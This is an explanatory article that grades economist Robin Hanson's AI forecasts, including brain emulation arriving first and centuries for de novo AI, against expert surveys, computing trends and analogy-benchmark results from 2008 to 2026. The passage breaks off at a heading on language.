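# Robin Hanson's forecasts of slow AI progress and brain emulation first, compared with events from 2008 to 2026

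## Who is Robin Hanson, and what did he forecast about AI?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a cofounder of the blog Overcoming Bias. He has published forecasts about artificial intelligence since 2008. He thinks machines that can match people at nearly all mental work are probably a century or more away, and that computer copies of human brains will probably reach that level before anything engineers design themselves. He also expects automation to keep spreading at roughly the slow pace of past decades. He usually attached a date, a rate of progress or betting odds to these views, so they can be compared with events up to December 2026.

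### Career

Hanson's caution about AI goes back to a mistake he made in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old graduate student in physics. After reading about dramatic new demonstrations of AI, he concluded that machines would soon outdo people at most thinking, quit school and went to Silicon Valley, as he recalled in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of experts' answers that the publication Return collected in the early 2020s. He then worked on AI for nine years, first at Lockheed and later at NASA's Ames centre, studying the use of probability in AI, which was unfashionable. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, Hanson recalls that after he presented a paper at the field's main international conference in 1991, a questioner asked how it could be AI, since it used mathematics.

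He later wrote that he had been "quite wrong" in 1983. Demonstrations of that kind had appeared in every decade since 1950, and each time many people thought human-level machines were close. He thinks we misjudge how much machines still lack because our own minds feel simple to us.

He left AI for social science, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1998 and has taught at George Mason since 1999, according to his curriculum vitae. His best-known work there is on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price serves as an estimate of the odds. That background helps explain why he often offers to bet on his forecasts. His university biography also lists *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated brains.

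Hanson does think AI is important, and he disagrees with people who expect it soon mostly about timing. In his answer for Return, he wrote that once human-level AI costs no more to rent than a human worker, the world economy could double every few months, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now.

### The terms he uses

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Hanson has long considered two ways of reaching it.

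Hanson described brain emulation in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Technicians scan one person's brain finely enough to record the place and type of every part of every neuron. Researchers model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer then runs all the parts together. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the result should behave as that person would. Hanson calls such a copy an "em". He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could build one if they knew how each type of cell processes signals, even without knowing why the brain works at higher levels.

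The other way is de novo AI, meaning AI that engineers build or train without copying a scanned brain. In 2008 Hanson mostly had hand-written programs in mind. Language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of it, are also de novo AI, though nobody writes their abilities in by hand. If a language model reached human level tomorrow, that would count as de novo AI arriving first, even though Hanson was not describing that method in 2008.

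Hanson forecasts by taking what is called the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take, for example, can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took instead of adding up the plumber's and the tiler's estimates, and the answer will usually be longer and more accurate. When the research group AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019 for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he counted earlier booms of excitement about AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and saw no good evidence that the one then under way differed in kind.

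The outside view can also lead to forecasts of rapid change, because much depends on which past cases the forecaster picks. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson applied it to economic growth. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, farming communities doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. These two sudden jumps in the growth rate suggest that another could come, and one of his comparisons put it at around 2075.

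### The 2008 debate

That choice of cases was central to Hanson's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote for the same blog. They argued in a long series of posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a fast takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability.

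Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He then pointed to a close real-world example, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The laboratory produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it did not take over any industry and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a self-improving AI should be an exception.

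Yudkowsky answered that the outside view works for problems with similar causes and fails when the causes themselves change. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but the engineers improving them thought at human speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, he argued, the old rate would be no guide. Hanson partly conceded the point, putting the chance that his own series of growth jumps would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

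On 18 November 2008 Hanson summarised where he and Yudkowsky stood. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed modestly on the route, with Hanson favouring brain emulation and Yudkowsky favouring direct programming. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

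Hanson argued in two sentences that emulation would probably come before success by programming. He said that experienced AI researchers thought success by programming was many decades off, and that trends in the relevant technologies suggested emulation in two to six decades.

### The forecasts by date

Hanson made two forecasts that are easy to confuse. The first covers only de novo AI, meaning AI built without emulating a brain. In 2012 he estimated, from an informal poll of researchers about progress in their own fields, that this route would take at least a century. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a book review for the magazine Reason, he estimated two to four centuries for many branches of AI and longer for a machine with broad human-level ability. The second forecast covers human-level machines by any route, including emulation, and is shorter. He gave both in *Humans,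 Your Organic Forms Will Soon Be Obsolete*, an interview that Fox Business ran in 2016, where he said that emulation was plausible within the next century or so and that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries at the rate of progress so far.

Hanson's forecast for AI by any route seems to have moved later. In 2008 he called it "more likely than not" within a century, which implies a median date before 2108. In his answer for Return, the median was about 2150. Some evidence points the other way. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that interviewed him after language models had become prominent, titled part of the interview "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". But the programme chose that wording, so it is weak evidence of what he believed.

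Hanson also expected economic data to show early signs if AI were about to replace workers on a large scale. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), he offered bets based on this view, some of them on the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), he argued that deep learning, the technique later used to build language models, suited only a few large problems. *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) reported a study of US jobs that he carried out with Keller Scholl.

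| Date | Forecast, with a few of the original words | Original page | When events can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | The best chance of human-level machines within a century is to "simply focus on copying the brain" | *Economics Of The Singularity* | By 2108 |
| November 2008 | Emulation in "about two to six decades"; "I guess emulation will come first" | *AI-Foom Debate* | 2028 to 2068 for the timing; no date for the order |
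| 2012 | For de novo AI, "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" | *AI Progress Estimate* | 2112 or later, if the rate of progress holds |
| December 2014 | US labor share "rather unlikely to fall below 40% by 2025"; computer hardware not above 5% of the US economy | *AI Boom Bet Offers* | 2025, now past |
| April 2015 | "Two to four centuries" for many branches of AI | *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* | 2215 or later, if the rate holds |
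| December 2016 | Deep learning cannot "remake the world economy in two decades"; "this boom must soon bust" | *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* | 2036 for the economy; no date for "soon" |
| 2020 | No automation revolution, "at least so far" | *No Recent Automation Revolution* | No date; new data can test it |
| Early 2020s | Median date for human-level AI "roughly 2150" | *When will computers be smarter than humans?* | No single year |
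| Early 2020s | "Pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" | *When will computers be smarter than humans?* | Early 2050s |

### How to grade them

The 2014 bets are the simplest to grade because their deadline has passed and official statistics determine whether each was won or lost. Winning a bet does not show that the statistic used was a good measure of AI progress.

Forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed are fairly marked "open" in 2026, with a note on whether events so far favor them. Some of these can be proved wrong long before they can be proved right. For example, "nothing within thirty years" could fail next year but cannot come true until the 2050s, so Hanson gets very little credit for its not having failed yet.

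A forecast with no date can be judged only by whether events have made it more or less likely. One of these is Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would come first. It will be settled when either emulations or other AI reach human level, and until then we can only compare how far each has come. His forecast that "this boom must soon bust" is harder to test because he did not say how soon, or how large a fall would count, and he applied it only to the extent that the boom rested on hopes of remaking the economy. The study of jobs is mainly a finding about 1999 to 2019, and it can be correct about those years but still be a poor guide to later ones.

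Hanson's date of 2150 is a median, meaning he thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. No event in 2026, not even the arrival of human-level AI, could strictly contradict that forecast, because he allowed a 50% chance of an earlier date. Human-level AI in 2026 would, however, contradict the thirty-year forecast he made alongside it.

A median forecast can lose credibility before its date arrives, as a made-up example shows. Ann's median for human-level AI is 2150 and Ben's is 2045. An onlooker starts out thinking Ann is four times as likely as Ben to be right. Then in 2026 a machine passes a hard test, which had a 5% chance of happening by then if Ann was right and a 50% chance if Ben was. The result was ten times as likely if Ben was right, so the onlooker's odds shift from 4 to 1 for Ann to 2.5 to 1 for Ben. Human-level AI has not arrived and Ann may still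 turn out to be right, but the onlooker now has good reason to prefer Ben's date.

Hanson would dispute the 5%. If striking demonstrations come along every decade, another one is almost as likely if Ann is right as if Ben is, so it should hardly change the odds. He would rather watch AI's share of income, the fraction of all payments in the economy that goes to AI. In the answer for Return, he described that share as very low and rising very slowly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which events count as evidence.

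In the 2019 interview, Hanson explained that an average wait of two centuries for human-level AI means a 1 in 200 chance every year only if it could arrive all at once. He expected many small steps instead, which makes an early surprise much less likely. But a forecast of long, steady progress also implies how capable AI should be by now, so rapid progress along the way counts against it more than it would count against a forecast of sudden arrival.

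AI progress has lately been faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Eighteen months is a short period for judging a forecast about 2150, but such evidence still changes an onlooker's estimate of the odds.

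Hanson's 2012 and 2015 forecasts include a condition, "at current rates of progress". If progress sped up afterwards, his estimate of centuries could be wrong even if his arithmetic was sound. Testing these two forecasts requires checking whether the researchers he polled had judged the rate correctly and whether it held.

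## How did a poll of experts lead him to expect centuries?

Hanson began his poll in August 2012 at a conference on uncertainty in AI, the specialty he had worked in two decades earlier. After the talks, he guessed that the probability-related parts of AI had covered about 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability since then. He asked a few others there who had been in the field as long, and reported that they roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to his blog post.

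Only about fifteen people answered the poll, but Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's argument in *AGI Timelines* (2016), pointed out that Hanson used no other method to estimate how many years de novo AI would take. Asya Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, thought his long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

### The question and the answers

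Hanson asked each expert what share of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered in the last twenty years. An answer of 5% meant that the field had closed a twentieth of the gap that existed at the start. He also asked whether progress had noticeably sped up or slowed down. He limited the poll to people with at least twenty years in their field, who could remember both ends of the period.

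He later added the rule that experts should judge a field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. For example, a group might have set out in 1993 to build a program that could follow any conversation, and ended up making very good spam filters. It would have succeeded at spam filtering but might have made little progress on its original aim. Hanson wanted experts to judge progress on the original aim, because anyone looking back can redefine a field around whatever happened to succeed.

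| Date | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2012 | Hanson and a few others at the conference | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| Oct 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| Dec 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| Oct 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No view recorded |
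| Oct 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No view recorded |
| Oct 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No view recorded |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Aug 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No figure; agreed with Cardie and Faltings | No view recorded |
| Sept 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
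| Jan 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | No view recorded |
| July 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No view recorded |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
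| July 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last five years |
| Sept 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No view recorded |

Norvig's answer can't be converted to a percentage, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which tabulates the replies, lists it as hard to fit in. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that deeper question answering still had far to go, and that machines had far surpassed people at retrieving a relevant page.

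Experts in the same area sometimes disagreed widely. Cardie put progress in language at 20% in 2013, and less than three years later Kautz put it at 10%. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules all at once, as in drawing up a timetable without clashes. Faltings and Kautz both thought machines had matched people at this two decades earlier, while Rossi, who specializes in the very similar area of constraint reasoning, said 10%. Presumably Rossi had a broader set of abilities in mind. Nobody defined "human level" for each field, so each expert had to decide what it meant.

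### From percentages to centuries

Suppose a field covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps going at the same speed. The whole distance then takes 20/*f* years. Twenty of those years have already passed, so 20/*f* − 20 remain. A share of 5% gives a total of 20/0.05 = 400 years, with 380 remaining, and a share of 10% gives a total of 200 years, with 180 remaining.

This rounds to Hanson's figure of two to four centuries. In *The Age of Em* he estimated that half of the subfields would take that long to reach human level, and reasoned that a broadly capable AI would take longer because it probably needs that level in most of them.

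Hanson used the point at which half the subfields arrive, so he could include Cardie, Faltings and Kautz without letting them change the result much. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a subfield is, as McCluskey argued. If subfields are tasks that a capable AI has to do, such as seeing or understanding speech, then the typical one is a sensible guide and the slow ones may matter even more. But if they are competing methods for producing intelligence, one good method can make the rest obsolete, and their slow progress hardly matters. Hanson's list includes both kinds. Robotic grasping is a task, while knowledge representation is closer to a method, since people need a machine to represent knowledge only as a means to something else.

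The rule about judging fields by their old definitions has the same problem. It stops people from counting only the successes, but it also makes them count the dead ends. AI was immature in the 1990s, and McCluskey expected many of its subfields to turn out to be dead ends.

The calculation also assumes constant speed, which matters more than the percentages do. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance and has 380 years to go at its old speed, but its speed now doubles every five years. In the first five years it does about 7 years' worth of work at the old speed, and in the next four five-year periods it does about 14, 29, 58 and 115. After 25 years it has done about 224 years' worth, and it finishes the 380 in year 29.

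If the remaining work would take *R* years at constant speed, but the speed doubles every *d* years, the wait is *d* × log₂(1 + 0.693*R*/*d*) years. The table applies this formula to four of the poll's answers, treating "under 1%" as 1%.

| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed | If speed doubles every 20 years | If speed doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 41 |
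| 5% | 380 | 76 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 23 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 | 18 |

At constant speed, answers of 1% and 20% imply waits that differ by 1,900 years. If speed doubles every five years, the difference is 23 years. Even if speed doubles only every twenty years, the wait implied by the typical answer of 5% falls from nearly four centuries to less than one. These figures start from the average speed of the past twenty years, so the waits would be shorter if progress had already begun to speed up.

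Nine of the answers included a view on whether the pace of progress was changing. Three reported no change, four a speedup and two a slowdown. No one who gave a view in 2012 saw acceleration. The last three people to give one, between July 2015 and July 2016, all did, and they all placed it within the previous five years, roughly when deep learning began to spread through the field. Three people are too few to establish much, but their answers are what one would expect early in an acceleration. In *AI Phase Change* (2016), McCluskey wrote that one of the weakest claims in *The Age of Em* was that AI progress had not been accelerating.

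### A larger survey with the same question

In 2012, Hanson suggested that someone should survey senior experts in other areas of AI. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues did something close to that in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They asked machine learning researchers which area they had worked in longest, and for how many years. Respondents then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the progress needed from that starting point for software to reach roughly human-level ability at the tasks studied in it. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there, or about the same in both.

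AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the two polls. For both, it assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, as Hanson did, and counts the wait for human-level AI from 2020.

| Group | Median wait from 2020 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll, 2012–2017 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 years | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their field | 142 years | 2162 |
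| At least 10 years in their field | 86 years | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years in their field | 24 years | 2044 |

The 372 years is simply an extrapolation from the most common answer in Hanson's poll, 5%, which gives 380 years from 2012, ending in 2392. The figure for all respondents to the 2016 survey is about a tenth as long. Of those respondents, 67% said progress was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people (44%) who gave Hanson a view.

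In February 2020, Hanson emailed AI Impacts with a possible explanation for the gap between their estimates. His poll included only people with twenty years in a field, so he asked AI Impacts to apply the same limit to its own survey. Doing so raised its estimated wait from 36 years to 142. The new estimate is still well under half of his, and it is based on eight people's answers.

Longer experience could produce longer estimates because newcomers overrate what they have seen, or because progress has sped up and a veteran's average includes many slow early years. For example, if a field covered 5% of the way to its goal in twenty years while its speed doubled every five, a little over half of that progress came in the last five years. Someone who joined five years ago and extrapolates from what they saw would estimate about 178 more years, while someone who joined twenty years ago would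 estimate 380. Both estimates are much too long if the doubling continues, especially the veteran's. The gap between newcomers and veterans in the survey was about sixfold, so a speedup like this would account for only part of it.

The two polls also covered different fields. Everyone in the 2016 survey worked in machine learning, and nobody reported analogical reasoning or knowledge representation as their area. If human-level AI needs separate progress in those areas, the survey left out some of the slowest fields, but if machine learning can solve the same problems, Hanson's poll gave those areas too much weight.

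On the fractional question, respondents who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who named a narrow part of it implied 44. The wait for the whole field should be longer, since the field cannot reach human level before its parts do.

### Why he trusted these answers over direct forecasts

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson acknowledged that researchers who are simply asked when human-level AI will arrive tend to say 40 or 50 years. He put little trust in those answers because, he said, people thinking about something distant and abstract apply a simple theory with too much confidence and neglect messy details. For example, someone can be sure of eventually having a happy marriage but quite unsure whether their current relationship will survive next week. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows what no one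 has managed to solve, and Hanson thought that person's sense of how far the field still has to go was the best available.

He supported this by pointing out that researchers contradict themselves. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years, but the median was 90 years among those asked about automating all occupations. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be later. Korzekwa and others repeated the survey in October 2023 and still found a gap, with median dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

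These contradictions are a good reason not to rely on any single date, but they do not show that the later date is better. If Hanson is right about why direct answers come out too early, his question should produce later dates than a direct question does when both go to the same group of researchers. In the 2016 survey, the direct question and his fractional question both gave a median of 2056. So the difference between 36 years and 372 seems to come mostly from whom Hanson asked and which fields they worked in, and much less from how he asked.

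Hanson's choice of people to poll drew criticism. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) listed the poll among surveys that had not picked their participants by any objective criterion, and described the sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask". In *Book Review*, a blog post on *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander (2016) objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favor of informal conversations, yet had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready.

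McCluskey was more sympathetic. Careful sampling and the outside view protect against different kinds of error, and McCluskey found nothing in forecasting experts' advice to show that either is better. McCluskey wanted to use both, and gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of de novo AI.

In the interview, Hanson said his method of judging from past experience works only while the field stays in "a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. By 2019 there was already reason to doubt that it had stayed in one. In *AI Phase Change*, McCluskey discusses a suggestion by the AI writer J. Storrs Hall that progress sped up around the mid-2000s, when research moved from universities into companies. McCluskey thought it quite likely that AI had begun to affect people's lives faster, but was less sure that it was approaching human intelligence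 any faster.

### Does the forecast ignore growth in money and computing?

Alexander argued that even if we had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance, we should expect the rest to go faster, because the future will have a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI research. Hanson had anticipated this argument in the book, where he wrote that more research funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress, and cited a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked it up and found that it was about government funding of agricultural research and crop yields, a very different subject from AI. In Hanson's defense, McCluskey noted that elsewhere the book cites a broader 2004 study by Ulku, which covered all research spending in 30 countries.

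Hanson gave the argument at more length in a later blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He wrote that, where economists have measured it, progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, and that most useful innovation does not come from formal research. He also argued that a larger economy has more resources for innovation, yet economic growth has stayed steady, which suggests that something offsets the extra resources, such as researchers solving the easiest problems first.

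The 2016 survey gives some support to Hanson's square-root rule. AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half the researcher effort, and the median answer was 30%. The rule predicts 29%. But under the same rule, a hundred times as many researchers would work ten times as fast, so 380 years of progress would take 38. To expect a constant speed, Hanson must also assume that problems get harder about as fast as resources grow. Steady growth in the whole economy is weak evidence that this happens in a single field where investment may grow much faster than the economy.

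Growth in computing power makes the difficulty more serious. In the two decades before the poll, the computing power that AI researchers could afford grew roughly a thousandfold. The 5 to 10% that Hanson's experts reported was what the field achieved with that growth. Extending the same rate for centuries implicitly assumes that computing power will keep growing too, or that it makes little difference.

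The first assumption implies an implausibly large amount of computing. At past rates, the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, and the world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. After 372 years, computing would be 10⁴⁸ times cheaper and budgets more than 10⁵ times larger, so the largest project could use about 10⁵³ times as much computing as in 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a leading language model of that year, with about 10²³ operations, so the figure would reach about 10⁷⁶. That is beyond what physics is likely to allow, and far more than any plausible estimate of the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which produced human intelligence. The 142-year figure from the 2016 survey's veterans leads to about 10⁴³ operations, which is still enormous but not absurd.

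One reply is that AI isn't held back by computing, because nobody would know how to build a human-level machine even with unlimited computing power. That may have been true in 2012. But Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he argued in *The Age of Em* that better algorithms have mostly come from better hardware, since faster machines let researchers try more ideas. (McCluskey gave this less than an even chance of being right, since the two could have improved together for some other reason.) The researchers in the 2016 survey also thought hardware mattered. Its cost had fallen by a factor of 20 in a decade, and their median guess was that AI would have progressed half as much if the cost had fallen by a factor of only 5.

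Hanson could also say that hardware growth will slow, and in *Researcher Returns Diminish* he did expect it to slow relative to other areas of innovation. Computing would then not accumulate to an absurd amount. But hardware growth helped produce the old rate of progress, so if it slowed, he would need some other reason to expect that rate to continue.

A simpler explanation is that the experts' percentages may not be evenly spaced in time. Someone who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year will have $100,000 after about 48 years and $1 million after about 72. If they conclude at $100,000 that reaching $1 million will take 480 years in total, because they are a tenth of the way there, their estimate is nearly seven times too long. An expert who says "5%" may also be right about the distance covered, while the inputs to the field keep multiplying and most of the visible progress comes near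 the end.

Human evolution offers some evidence for this. Our brains have only a few times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, yet few people would say that a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities was nine-tenths of the way to human level. In the 2019 interview, Hanson attributed the difference to modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking, which took our ancestors past a threshold after which culture could accumulate. He was arguing that no single great change in the brain was responsible, and he may be right. But if small improvements near a threshold can matter that much, extending a straight line from the early percentages is a poor way to estimate when a machine will cross it.

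The argument from computing mainly undermines the step from "5% in twenty years" to "nearly four centuries left", and would do so even if every expert had judged the past correctly. It does not give a date of its own. When Hanson later gave his median date of 2150, he argued from AI's share of income and did not mention the poll.

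## Did the fields in the poll move as slowly as the experts implied?

Each answer in Hanson's poll implies how far its field should have come by the end of 2026 at the same speed. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance from its 1992 level to human ability in twenty years, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. By the end of 2026 it should have gained about 3.5 more points, reaching 8.5%. Language should have reached about 33% by Claire Cardie's estimate and 15% by Henry Kautz's. Robotic grasping and computer-assisted training should both still be below 2%, and explanation below 1%.

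Hanson, not the experts, assumed that progress would continue at a constant speed. If a field has moved much faster since the poll, that counts against his extrapolation, but the expert may still have been right about the previous twenty years.

There is no agreed way to measure these distances, so no test can show that a field stands at 8.5%. We can still ask whether all of a field's progress since the poll could amount to only three or four percentage points.

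### Christiano's check in 2022

In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went through the oldest entries and concluded that Hanson's method produced "terrible predictions all over the place".

To test analogy, he gave an OpenAI language model ten questions picked at random from a list of letter puzzles that Mitchell had studied, and it got nine right. He thought the language field had covered much more than another 20% in a decade, because it was becoming hard to name a task at which models were worse than people. He had no measurement for robotic grasping, but thought it would be very hard to argue that the field had moved less than 10% in ten years.

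He could not properly grade the other entries. He skipped knowledge representation, Murray Shanahan's field, because he did not know what the term covered. He did not know how to measure computer-assisted training, though he suspected any reasonable measure would show far more than 5% in ten years. In early vision, Timothy Meese's field, he thought machines were close to human level or past it. But Meese may have meant how well scientists understand human vision, in which case his answer does not belong in a poll about AI.

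Apart from the ten puzzles, this was one informed person's judgment, and Christiano already thought the poll uninformative. He also expected experts to give much higher percentages if asked the same question again, but he did not ask them. Researchers have since tested analogy much more carefully.

### Analogical reasoning

In a typical letter-string puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter of abc moved forward by one. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits and gives pqrd, but people rarely choose that answer.

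Some puzzles require a bigger change of viewpoint. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Nothing comes after z, and *ARCANA* (2026) points out that dropping the z is not a satisfying answer. A neater one is wyz, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward. The question Christiano's model missed was similar. If a becomes ab, what does z become? The model answered zb, and Christiano presumed the intended answer was zy.

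The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. Mitchell worked with Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved them.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string puzzle. One possible explanation was that the model had seen many similar puzzles in its training text. Lewis and Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by inventing new alphabets. Some had between 2 and 20 letters out of order, others used symbols instead of letters, and the alphabet to use was printed in every question. On the simplest puzzles, across all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with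 the ordinary one, but the models did much worse with the new ones. On the hardest puzzles, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in GPT-4 on puzzles where the solver fills in the missing number in a grid. GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72% when the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%.

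Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the difficulty with unfamiliar alphabets was counting, not analogy. Finding the letter after m in a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which GPT-4 did badly. It solved about 22% of the shuffled puzzles unaided, but roughly matched people when it could write and run code, which it used only to turn letters into positions. When the researchers told the same model not to run code, its score fell back to about 22%.

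Counting does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, gave simple puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four language models.

| Group | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
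| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 could name the letters before and after a given letter about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogies got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. However, the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), too few to work through a puzzle in writing. The models also date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

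Mitchell's group did test reasoning models, using a different kind of puzzle. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARCANA* likens these puzzles to two-dimensional letter-string puzzles. ConceptARC is an easier set, built around simple ideas such as inside and outside.

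Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the ConceptARC puzzles when it received the grids as numbers. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. When o3 received pictures, it solved 6%, or 29% if it could run code.

The researchers also asked each solver to state the rule. When o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers to the number grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the idea the puzzle was meant to test. For people the figure was about 7%, though the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary number that stood for their color. That rule fitted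 the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

This is good evidence that the models of 2025 often solved such puzzles differently from people, and that some of their methods would fail on new cases. A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), found harsher results on 1,600 puzzles written for it, but it tested only models that anyone can download, which leaves out the strongest ones. The best model tested averaged 63% and solved all ten test grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

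Other systems have done much better on harder puzzles from the ARC family. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the original puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in one year. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on it rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July.

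In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between requests. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These games test exploration and planning as well as analogy, but they do test whether a system can cope with rules it has not seen before, an ability Lewis and Mitchell had found lacking.

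Even small models can now do the basic letter puzzles. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, after seeing two examples, two small models largely solved puzzles that move the last letter forward. They had more trouble with puzzles that move the first letter back.

A total gain of 3.5 percentage points since 2012 does not fit these results. Mitchell may have been right that the field covered 5% in the twenty years before she answered, but it has moved faster since.

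### Language

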